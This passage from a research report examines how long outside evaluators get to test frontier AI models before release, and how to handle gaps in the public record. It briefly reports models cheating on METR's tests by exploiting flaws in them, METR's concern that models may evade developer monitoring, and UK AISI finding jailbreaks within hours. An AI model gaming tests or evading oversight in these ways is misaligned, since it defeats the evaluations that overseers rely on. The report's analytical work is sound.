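The table shows opposite trends depending on which rows are compared. METR had six days with o1-preview and three weeks with GPT-5 eleven months later, more than triple the time. Six months after that, UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, which is 86% less than METR's 21 days with GPT-5, but this comparison changes the evaluator, the developer and the unit.

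Yearly averages don't reliably show how the time evaluators get has changed. The METR–OpenAI and UK AISI–Anthropic rows have six published windows for 2025, which average 13 days if "three weeks" means 21, but only one for 2026, UK AISI's three working days. The average falls mainly because METR, which had the longer windows, gave no length for GPT-5.6 Sol and so is missing from the 2026 figure.

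Changes in who appears in the data can do this even when nobody's window changes. Suppose METR's windows average *m* days, UK AISI's average *u* days, and METR accounts for a share *w* of the entries:

pooled average = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *u*

Suppose METR always gets 14 days and UK AISI always gets seven. If METR's share of the entries falls from three-quarters to one-quarter, the pooled average drops 29%, from 12.25 days to 8.75, even though each evaluator gets as much time as before.

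Figures for older OpenAI models make the comparison harder still. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. Its red teamers had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before launch, and continued testing until late June. These dates cover whole red-teaming campaigns, and OpenAI didn't say how long any one person had access. Comparing them with METR's six days on o1-preview would make access appear to have fallen from months to days, even if no single evaluator's time was cut that much.

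Following one evaluator's work with one developer gives a safer comparison. The time METR had to evaluate OpenAI's models grew from about a week in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR judged that model to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, so there may have been less to evaluate. The sheet should record whether each release was a new generation or an update, so researchers can compare similar releases.

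UK AISI's testing windows for Anthropic's models were seven days for Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. In weekdays, that is five, six (if "8 days" means calendar days) and three. The five is an upper limit because it counts every weekday up to the launch, and Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week. UK AISI's time therefore halved between the two Opus models, while CAISI's window stayed at one week. It is too early to call this a trend, with only three releases and different results for the two institutes.

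The table also leaves out every release whose testers published no window, so miclchen warns that it may not be representative. Putting bounds on the missing windows is a separate problem.

### The longest windows companies report

Companies have also answered survey questions about time. In the Winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute published the longest continuous access that companies said they had given any external evaluator before deployment:

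| Company and model | Longest access | At least 20 business days? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Unclear |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Yes |

xAI did best on these answers, but nobody outside the company can confirm its figure because it named no evaluator. OpenAI's answer can be checked against miclchen's dates. Google's figure is for an updated version of a model already in use. A maximum also doesn't show how long the typical evaluator got. A company that gave one tester five weeks and nine others three days would report the same maximum as one that gave all ten five weeks.

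Evaluators can also do less with each day of access if the developer limits how much they can use the model. Google and xAI said that evaluators had higher quotas than ordinary customers but still faced caps, such as a daily limit on tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used 170 tasks and allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt. With a hypothetical cap of 100 million tokens a day, attempting every task once could take up to 54 days. METR found that the model gained little beyond five million tokens, and at that budget the same tests would fit into nine days. The sheet should therefore have a column for usage limits next to the dates.

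Staffing matters for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues assume a constant number of staff when they compare time frames, so a longer window always means more expert hours. In practice, staffing varies widely. Microsoft's red team put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 for several weeks, while some of Gemini 1.5 Pro's outside testers worked part-time. Person-days are the best measure of active work when an evaluator reports them.

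### The benchmark of 20 business days

The figure of 20 business days comes from two 2025 documents. An appendix to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, calls a period of at least that length "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" to carry out the stages of evaluating "substantially novel systems".

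The code and AEF-1 are both less strict than summaries suggest. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the code requires signatories to give evaluators 20 business days, but the code's phrase "appropriate for most" leaves room for exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories can go without independent evaluators if a model is already proven comparably safe, or if they can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts. AEF-1 covers only novel systems. A ten-day window therefore misses the benchmark but doesn't by itself show that the developer broke a commitment.

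The sentences quoted from the two documents don't specify which days to count. AEF-1 refers to carrying out the stages of an evaluation, which best fits days of active work. The code's "period" could mean a period of access or of work. A coder should apply the benchmark to each quantity separately and publish every result.

The code dates from July 2025. Among the releases since then with a published window, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 reach 20 business days on any count. GPT-5's window is measured from first access to release, and GPT-5.6's is measured to the public launch for its four red-teaming groups. The others fall well short, with 11 weekdays from first access to release for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, five before launch for UK AISI with Sonnet 4.5, and six for SecureBio with GPT-5.5.

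SecureBio says its practices expand on AEF-1 and that it follows them in every assessment. Six weekdays need not conflict with that, because SecureBio already had its tests and a successor to GPT-5.4 may not count as substantially novel. But if evaluators can treat each new flagship as an update to the last, the benchmark will almost never apply, however much the models change over several releases.

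### What a short window rules out

Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of an evaluator running out of time. Apollo received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on Thursday 5 February. That left at most eight weekdays for testing before launch, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest. According to a system card passage quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and decided not to give any formal assessment.

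A count of named evaluators would include Apollo for Opus 4.6, because Apollo had the model before release, so the sheet needs another column for whether the evaluator reached a conclusion. The episode shows that an evaluator that needs new experiments can't finish in a window long enough only for existing ones. It isn't clear from the public account whether Apollo asked for more time or whether Anthropic would have given it, so the episode doesn't show that Anthropic refused.

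Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can try basic prompts, standard attacks and public benchmarks, which often reveal only the obvious problems. Evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model, or repeat tests that failed. By this standard, even METR's three weeks on GPT-5 were short.

A few hours of testing is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but far too little to show that it holds. According to OpenAI, UK AISI often needed only hours to develop universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards, and it found them in every round of testing up to launch. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks even after OpenAI had addressed the reported ones. Short testing windows therefore most weaken reassuring conclusions, which are the ones developers most want to cite at launch.

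Tests are also getting longer. In OpenAI's search for software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol sustained research campaigns for several days. An evaluator with three working days could run such a test at most once, with no time to rerun it after a mistake. UK AISI's most intensive tests take several weeks, so it couldn't have finished them in the time it had to test Opus 4.6 unless it started them on an earlier model.

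People then have to read the results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an automatic monitor to check 385 runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test to get credit without solving the task. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff judged 14 of them to be real cheating. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

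The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the same judgement. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and considered neither figure robust. METR attributes this lack of robustness to the model's behaviour, so a longer evaluation window might not have helped. It also argues that traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't establish whether later models have only become better at evading the developer's monitoring. METR says this takes deep access to internal systems, so for such questions the kind of access matters more than the number of days.

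Evaluators also tend to get better access and more time together, which makes the effects hard to separate. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better evaluation methods had made the GPT-5 assessment more meaningful than earlier ones. METR also had more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the extra days.

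### The case for shorter windows

Long evaluation windows take up the developer's staff time and can delay releases. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks, and add that a short test can still give some confidence that a model is below a danger threshold.

Their more interesting objection is that the model may change a lot over 20 business days, leaving the evaluator with findings about a version that nobody will use. METR's first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, was out of date within three days. If OpenAI had given METR access two weeks earlier, METR would have spent the extra time on a still earlier version.

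That is an argument for splitting the window more than for shortening it. An evaluator can use early checkpoints to prepare its tests and find the broken ones, as METR did, and then run all the tests on the final version. This works only if the developer stops changing the model for long enough. Three weeks with early checkpoints followed by one week with a frozen final checkpoint would probably be more useful than four weeks with a model that changes every few days.

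Experienced testers also need less time. OpenAI says the groups attacking its safeguards have worked with it over many launches and build up their methods, so they don't start from scratch with each model. The same must be true of any evaluator with an established set of tests. This makes a short window easier to defend for an incremental update than for a model that does something new. Apollo knew Anthropic's models from earlier releases but still lacked experiments it needed.

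A developer could reasonably choose a short window for a minor update. Readers can judge that choice only if the developer publishes the dates and explains why it considers the update minor.

### Testing time inside the company

The developer's own testing belongs in a separate column, because staff can start testing a model as soon as it exists. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before launching it in March 2023. That time included improving the model as well as testing it, so it can't be compared directly with the windows above.

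In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave its own staff and outside groups for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

METR's testing windows neither confirm nor refute the newspaper's account. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 that February and about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, which came out the same month as the article. But its earliest published window with OpenAI was six days, for o1-preview, so there is no months-long window to compare these with. Other outside groups may well have had less time than METR did in 2025, and more in 2023. A coder should enter the Financial Times report as a press account covering several testers, and shouldn't convert "months to days" into numbers for any particular release.

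OpenAI's reply is somewhat convincing for automated tests. The company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models. That would take 29 days on 1,000 GPUs but less than three on 10,000, so the amount of computation is a better measure of automated testing than the number of days. The reply is less convincing for work that people do, such as devising new experiments or deciding whether a model cheated. A day of that work can miss a lot, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview did.

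Because a developer may use a model internally before releasing it, it is unclear whether the window should end at release or when internal use begins. OpenAI says outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it starts. For its forecast in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR assumed that OpenAI might have been using similarly capable models internally 60 days before release. METR chose that figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. If that figure were right for Codex-Max itself, METR would have received its first checkpoint about six weeks after OpenAI's staff began using the model, leaving it no time to test before internal use.

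## Dealing with gaps in the public record

METR didn't know the real figure for OpenAI's internal use, so it had to assume one. Researchers who work from public documents often lack facts too, and many cells on their coding sheets will stay at "not stated". They can still get useful results if they record why each fact is missing and don't count missing facts as "no".

### Why facts are missing

The coder should add a column for the cause of each gap, because some gaps come with proof that testing took place and others come with no evidence at all. Most of these examples are from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index:

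| Cause | What is missing | What the coder can still enter |
|---|---|---|
| Never disclosed | How long UK AISI had Claude Opus 4.7 before release | UK AISI tested the model |
| Disclosed without names | Google's outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro | At least two organisations tested it |
| Confidentiality agreement | Unpublished results of outside tests on GPT-5.5 | Evaluators' names and the domains they tested |
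| Redacted for security | Details of METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring | The review took place |
| Classified | Contents of the US government's framework for cyber tests | The framework exists |
| Survey not answered | Any outside testing of xAI's Grok 4.1 | Nothing |

Google has since become more open about who tests its models. It told the institute that Apollo Research and the security companies Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. That doesn't fill the cell for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because different groups may have tested that model.

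Confidentiality agreements vary in how much they restrict disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, and both require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets participants say that its programme exists and that they belong to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear five biology questions. Its agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, so if no participant ever announces a win, that is very weak evidence that nobody won. These bounties don't count as pre-deployment testing, but agreements covering access before deployment also make the absence of public reports weak evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the public rarely sees the terms of such contracts, and that public information rarely establishes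 whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

The reason for a redaction can be hard to confirm. Security is a likely reason to leave flaws in OpenAI's monitoring out of the public summary, but the evaluators couldn't disclose the company's redactions, so outsiders can't check. The coder should mark the reason as "probable" unless a source states it.

Developers aren't responsible for every gap. OpenAI told the institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including for some testing by CAISI and UK AISI. This preference may explain why some of CAISI's evaluations are unpublished, and it needs a separate code from classification.

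xAI was one of the four companies that did not answer the July 2026 survey, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports. It had answered the 2025 survey, so the Index has a long testing window for Grok 4 and nothing for Grok 4.1. A coder who saw only the 2026 edition might take xAI for a company that never discloses such things.

Readers can easily mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. In 2026, the institute began asking about evaluators' ties to the companies. OpenAI listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it. It omitted Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio, although it listed all three as having no role in its governance. OpenAI didn't say whether these three have financial ties, so the entry should be "not stated" with a note. The omission suggests that they do, which is plausible because OpenAI offers to pay all its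 assessors.

### How gaps distort a trend

The most common mistake is to count "not stated" as "no". Suppose outside organisations test a share *p* of releases, and the developer discloses a share *d* of those tests. The coder then sees:

observed share = *p* × *d*

Suppose the share of models tested by outside groups stays at 60%, while the share of those tests that are disclosed rises from 25% to 75%. The share of models publicly known to have had outside testing would then rise from 15% to 45%, so outside testing would seem to triple even though only disclosure had changed.

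The count of Google's named evaluators rises from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to three for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google used outside testers for both models, so the change from zero to some is a change in naming. Meta's count rises from zero for Llama 4 to as many as eight for Muse Spark, though some of the eight may have helped design tests rather than run them. Meta's rise is harder to interpret because the Index has no information on whether Llama 4 had outside testing. Meta may have increased its outside testing, its disclosure or both.

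Leaving out the missing cases usually overstates how common testing is, because companies seldom announce that they skipped a test. Suppose half of all releases have outside testing, and developers disclose 80% of the tests they arranged but only 10% of their decisions not to arrange one. The coder finds a "yes" for 40% of releases and a "no" for 5%. Among releases with an answer, the share tested is 40/45, or 89%, when the true figure for all releases is 50%.

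How unknowns are counted makes a large difference to the 2026 survey results on external testing, which were four yeses, one no and four unknowns. The share of yeses is 44% if unknowns count as "no" and 80% if they are left out. The second figure would be 100% if Z.ai had not openly answered "no".

The length of a testing window may also affect whether anyone reports it, since nobody has much reason to write about an ordinary one. A company has an incentive to mention a long window, as xAI did in 2025. A short one may become public because it explains why an evaluator reached no conclusion, as with Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6.

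When only some evaluation windows become public, the published average can change even if the windows don't. For example, eight releases a year might have windows of 4, 5, 9, 10, 11, 12, 22 and 25 days, the same every year. If only the two longest become public in the first year and only the two shortest in the second, the published average falls from 23.5 days to 4.5. This effect could push an average in either direction, but too few real cases are known to measure its strength.

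### Calculating bounds

Instead of guessing what the missing answers are, a researcher can calculate the lowest and highest results they would allow. For a yes-or-no question with *y* yeses and *u* unknowns among *n* releases:

*y* / *n* ≤ true share ≤ (*y* + *u*) / *n*

The lower bound treats every unknown as a "no", and the upper bound treats every unknown as a "yes".

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table of eight flagship models shows how missing data limits an estimate of the share that any outside evaluator had for more than three weeks before release. Google and xAI reported that an evaluator had that long. OpenAI's longest window was at most three weeks. Anthropic's entry gives only the date on which UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5, a week before release, but Charnock and colleagues report that both UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week. The table has no window for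 Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. With two yeses, two noes and four unknowns, the share lies between 2 of 8 (25%) and 6 of 8 (75%).

The result depends on which claims the researcher accepts:

| Treatment of the evidence | Yes | No | Unknown | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims accepted | 2 | 2 | 4 | 25% to 75% |
| xAI's claim treated as unknown | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12.5% to 75% |
| xAI's and Google's claims treated as unknown | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0% to 75% |
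| Claims accepted, but no other source used for Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25% to 87.5% |

Rejecting xAI's claim lowers the lower bound but leaves the upper bound unchanged, because the claim may still be true. xAI named no evaluator, so its claim is weak evidence of a long window. Google didn't name its testers either, and its window is for an updated version of a model already in use. A study that requires a named evaluator would therefore have no confirmed window longer than three weeks. It should report 0% to 75% as its main result, with 25% to 75% next to it for comparison.

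The width of these bounds is the share of answers that are missing. Finding one company's answer narrows them by 12.5 percentage points, but adding more releases with equally poor records won't narrow them. This makes them different from a confidence interval, which covers the uncertainty from studying a sample and usually narrows as the sample grows.

Bounds work less well for the average window because a missing window has no natural maximum, so the upper bound depends on the maximum the researcher assumes. The median isn't much better here, since with four of the eight windows missing it could be close to zero or above five weeks. The share of windows above a fixed length is more useful because each missing window can change it by only a limited amount.

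### Comparing two years

Bounds for two years also give bounds for the change between them:

- Lowest possible change: later lower bound − earlier upper bound
- Highest possible change: later upper bound − earlier lower bound

In the July 2026 Index, OpenAI and Google each reported that their longest window was more than two weeks and at most three. Z.ai said it had commissioned no testing before release, which counts as a "no" here. The other five companies from the earlier table have no stated length. The share is therefore between 0 of 8 and 5 of 8, excluding Mistral, which wasn't in that table.

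Among the companies with an answer, the share with long windows fell from two of four to none of three. The bounds, however, allow anything from a fall of 75 percentage points to a rise of 37.5, so the two tables can't establish whether long windows became rarer. A rise would be certain only if the later lower bound were above the earlier upper bound.

Comparing models from a single company can give firmer results. Google's longest window shortened from more than three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to at most three weeks for 3.1 Pro, which may be partly because Google doesn't consider 3.1 Pro a new flagship. OpenAI's longest window was in the same range both times, and xAI's went from more than five weeks to unknown.

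### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

Researchers can narrow the range by making an assumption about the missing companies, as long as they state it. They could assume, for example, that companies without an answer were no more likely to allow long windows than those with one. In the 2025 table, half of the companies with an answer allowed long windows, so at most two of the four without one would have. The upper bound then falls from 75% to 50%.

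This assumption is reasonable because a company that gave evaluators six weeks would gain by mentioning it. But a company may refuse surveys by policy, or give testers generous access under contracts that keep the dates secret. The report should therefore give the 25% to 50% range alongside the wider one.

A company's general openness is a poor basis for filling gaps in its public record. Anthropic earned the highest grade for information sharing in the 2026 Index and answered the survey, yet the Index has no window for Opus 4.7. The institute acknowledges a similar problem in its own grades. Because companies control what they disclose, it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice.

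### Reports under California's SB 53

New laws will make some of the missing facts public. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers to publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law's text, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

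The report must state the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law counts access for outside users as deployment, but not access for evaluators. Its timing therefore fits the definition of release used here, even for a limited preview.

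A requirement to publish release dates would help with models such as Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, whose cards don't give them. If xAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train them, the law requires it to publish the date, though not necessarily in the card.

Developers can comply with SB 53 by putting the required information in a system card, so a search for documents titled "SB 53 report" would miss most of the relevant evidence. Cards from 2026, such as those for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, may already be used to comply. The coder should record whether a card mentions the law and apply the same scoring rules either way.

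Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53 before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the company as the first major AI developer to detail its compliance plans. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduces the document, which describes how the company assesses cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The framework is company-wide, so it doesn't belong in the bundle of results for any one release.

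The law leaves several columns to the developer's discretion. The required contents don't include evaluators' names, their level of access or the dates they had the model. A developer could therefore summarize the "extent" of evaluators' involvement without saying how long they had the model, as OpenAI does for most evaluators in its GPT-5.6 card. The definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful oversight, or evade control. It doesn't cover mass persuasion, so the manipulation row of the test grid may stay empty.

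Facts about internal use will mostly stay secret. Large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries and reports of serious incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so a coder can't connect it to a release.

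SB 53's rule on redactions may be its most useful contribution to the sheet, because readers should be able to tell that something is missing and record the stated reason. Developers may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

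These reports are still the developers' own accounts. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against SB 53 as a national standard, but nothing in the law's text contradicts it on this point. A claim in one of these reports deserves more weight than an anonymous survey claim and less than an evaluator's published log.

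### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same clause on the extent of outside evaluation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces how legislators in both states considered making third-party evaluation mandatory and then settled for disclosure. A developer that reports outside evaluation under either law has therefore chosen to use it, and a developer can legally report none. The laws could produce explicit statements that no outside evaluators were used, which the record badly lacks. If a developer publishes one document to satisfy both states, the coder should count it once.

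Illinois's SB 315 includes the same disclosure and adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. For companies that already qualify as large frontier developers, the audits begin on 1 January 2028. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, what it reviewed and how, and whether it had any conflicts of interest.

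This would provide information on independence that evaluation reports have usually lacked. The July 2026 Index lists independent review of the company's own safety evaluations as "Not Mentioned" for all nine flagship models. The auditor will also see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, so it can check facts that other readers can't. However, an audit covers a company's compliance over a year, so it belongs in the table of company-wide projects. It may not cover how long METR had with a particular model.

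The EU's code of practice has the broadest scope. CSIS notes that the EU's rules also cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out. The code asks signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, so a full model report could fill many cells. But developers send the full reports to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for a public summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary can leave out sensitive details. Until a summary appears, the coder can't treat a developer's signature on the code as evidence that any particular test took place.

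Two more California laws may help identify auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, creating standards for auditors and a state registry of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must register from 2029, though the governor has ordered some deadlines brought forward by about a year. The laws specify what an audit report must contain but don't require AI companies to get an audit, so the registry will show which firms are allowed to carry out audits, not whether they have done so. The rules may change again. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation,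 including continuing oversight of developers.

### Using legal disclosures without creating a false trend

Legally required reports will improve the data much more for some companies and years than for others. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the computation set as the threshold in California's SB 53, so a similar model released today would not need a report under that law. The law also does not require reports on models released before 2026, so it would not fill any of the four unknown windows in the November 2025 table.

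If a law leads developers to start reporting in 2026 what they already did in 2024, a chart will show a jump in the year the law took effect. To detect this, the coder should record whether a law required each disclosure. Researchers can then check whether the jump also appears for facts that no law covers, such as the length of testing windows, and for models below the legal thresholds. Neither check is conclusive, since companies that improve their reporting for legal reasons may also volunteer information the law doesn't require.

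Each fact needs two dates, one for when the event happened and one for when the public learned of it. If an Illinois audit published in 2028 reveals an outside test from 2026, the test belongs in 2026 on a chart of testing practice and in 2028 on a chart of disclosure.

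## Combining the measures and using the result

Once the coding sheet is full, a researcher has five results for every release and could add them up to produce a ranking or a single trend line. Two well-known indices already give each AI company an overall score, but pre-deployment evaluation makes up only a small part of both, and both have changed so much between editions that their totals can't show how evaluation has developed.

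### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities use this index to measure how much companies disclose about their flagship models. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, cover what goes into a model (such as training data and computation), the model itself, and what happens after release.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Who compiled the information | Indicators |
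|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | The companies for 7, the researchers for 6 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

The 21-point rise in 2024 came mostly from a change in method. The researchers searched for public information in 2023, but asked companies to submit reports in 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 points to 75 with the same model, Jurassic-2. The model had already been released when it scored 25, so none of its 50-point rise can reflect a change in pre-deployment evaluation.

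The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The founders had said in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they would adjust the indicators as the field changed, and in 2025 they replaced or rewrote almost all of them, often with stricter requirements. The companies changed too. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, list six companies that appeared in every edition, and their scores averaged 36, then 54, then 43. Keeping the companies fixed therefore reduces the fall from 17 points to 11. (The paper gives two different 2025 scores for both Anthropic and Meta. This calculation uses 46 and 31, which reproduce the published average for all 13 companies.)

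Some of those 11 points may reflect who prepared the reports more than how open the companies were. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers prepared averaged 25. Companies that take part may be more open, and Wan and colleagues found some evidence of this. On six indicators that anyone could check from public material, the companies that prepared reports still did better, by 4.6 points to 3.5. But taking part also raises scores, since companies' replies to their initial scores raised the average by 9.7 points. In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the centre behind the index.

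The larger problem is that few of the points concern evaluation. Going by their names and short definitions, 14 of the original 100 indicators and nine of the 2025 indicators are about evaluating capabilities, risks or safeguards. None of the nine covers how long testers had. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second in 2025 with 72 points, and OpenAI came seventh with 35. Yet OpenAI met 60% of the indicators on risks, while Writer met 40%. OpenAI fell behind mainly on training data, computation and other subjects that have little to do with testing.

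A researcher should therefore use the evaluation indicators and ignore the total. The indicators give a useful snapshot of 2025. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Five named the outside parties that evaluated risks. This snapshot is becoming outdated. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported that the index was still in its third edition in October 2026. That edition scored OpenAI on o3 and Anthropic on Claude 4.

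### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index relies on expert judgement instead of a checklist. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators and gave each company a letter grade in six domains, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. Risk Assessment, the domain closest to pre-deployment evaluation, has six of the 37 indicators.

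| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk Assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

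The overall grade can mislead anyone interested in evaluation. xAI failed overall but passed Risk Assessment, while Z.ai and Alibaba passed overall but failed Risk Assessment. OpenAI's overall grade fell in the same edition where, according to the Future of Life Institute, it took the lead in Risk Assessment.

OpenAI's fall was also very small. It scored 2.28, and a C+ seems to require 2.3. If the institute weights all 42 of a company's grades equally (seven reviewers times six domains), OpenAI would have kept its C+ if about three of its grades had been one step higher, such as a C+ instead of a C.

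A change of reviewers could easily have a larger effect. Replacing one of the seven with someone who grades a full letter lower would take 0.14 off every company's score. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't correct for this. Reviewers who stay may also reasonably become stricter as models become more dangerous, so the same testing could earn a C in one edition and a D two years later.

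The number of companies has also changed, from six in the first edition, in November 2024, to nine in July 2026. Comparing average grades across editions would therefore mix the effect of adding companies with changes at the existing ones. The grades are much more useful for comparing companies within one edition, because the Future of Life Institute gave a single panel evidence on all nine companies up to the same date.

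### Four OpenAI releases side by side

The alternative to a ready-made index is to use the five measures directly. Four OpenAI releases, one from each year, show what this looks like:

| Measure | GPT-4 (2023) | o1 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own system card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk domains tested, out of five | At least 2 | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 4 |
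| Named evaluators outside government | 1 | At least 2 | 7 | At least 4 |
| Government testing | No; no institute existed | Institutes' own report | Mention | Developer's summary |
| Longest outside access | Not stated | Not stated | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 |

No measure in this profile rises at every step. GPT-5 had the most named evaluators, and o1 had the fullest public account of government testing. All four models have a card, so the first row doesn't distinguish them.

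Several cells are incomplete. For GPT-5.5, manipulation is the only domain marked "not stated". The three older models have more gaps, which a coder could reduce by reading their cards in full. For example, o1's card may well include a manipulation test, because o1 came out before OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. The count of two evaluators for o1, METR and Apollo Research, assumes that both had the model before release. The count for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's survey answers, which name METR, Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio. METR had six days with o1-preview, but that was a separate release, so the figure can't be used in o1's time cell.

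### Turning the profile into a score

To add up the rows, a researcher first has to put them on a common scale. One reasonable scheme gives each release between 0 and 1 for each measure:

- **System card**: 1 for a card of its own.
- **Domains**: the number tested, divided by five.
- **Evaluators**: the number named, divided by five, with no extra credit beyond five.
- **Government testing**: one-third for a mention, two-thirds for a developer's summary, 1 for an institute's own report.
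- **Time**: weekdays of access divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1.

With *x* for these values and *w* for weights that add up to 1:

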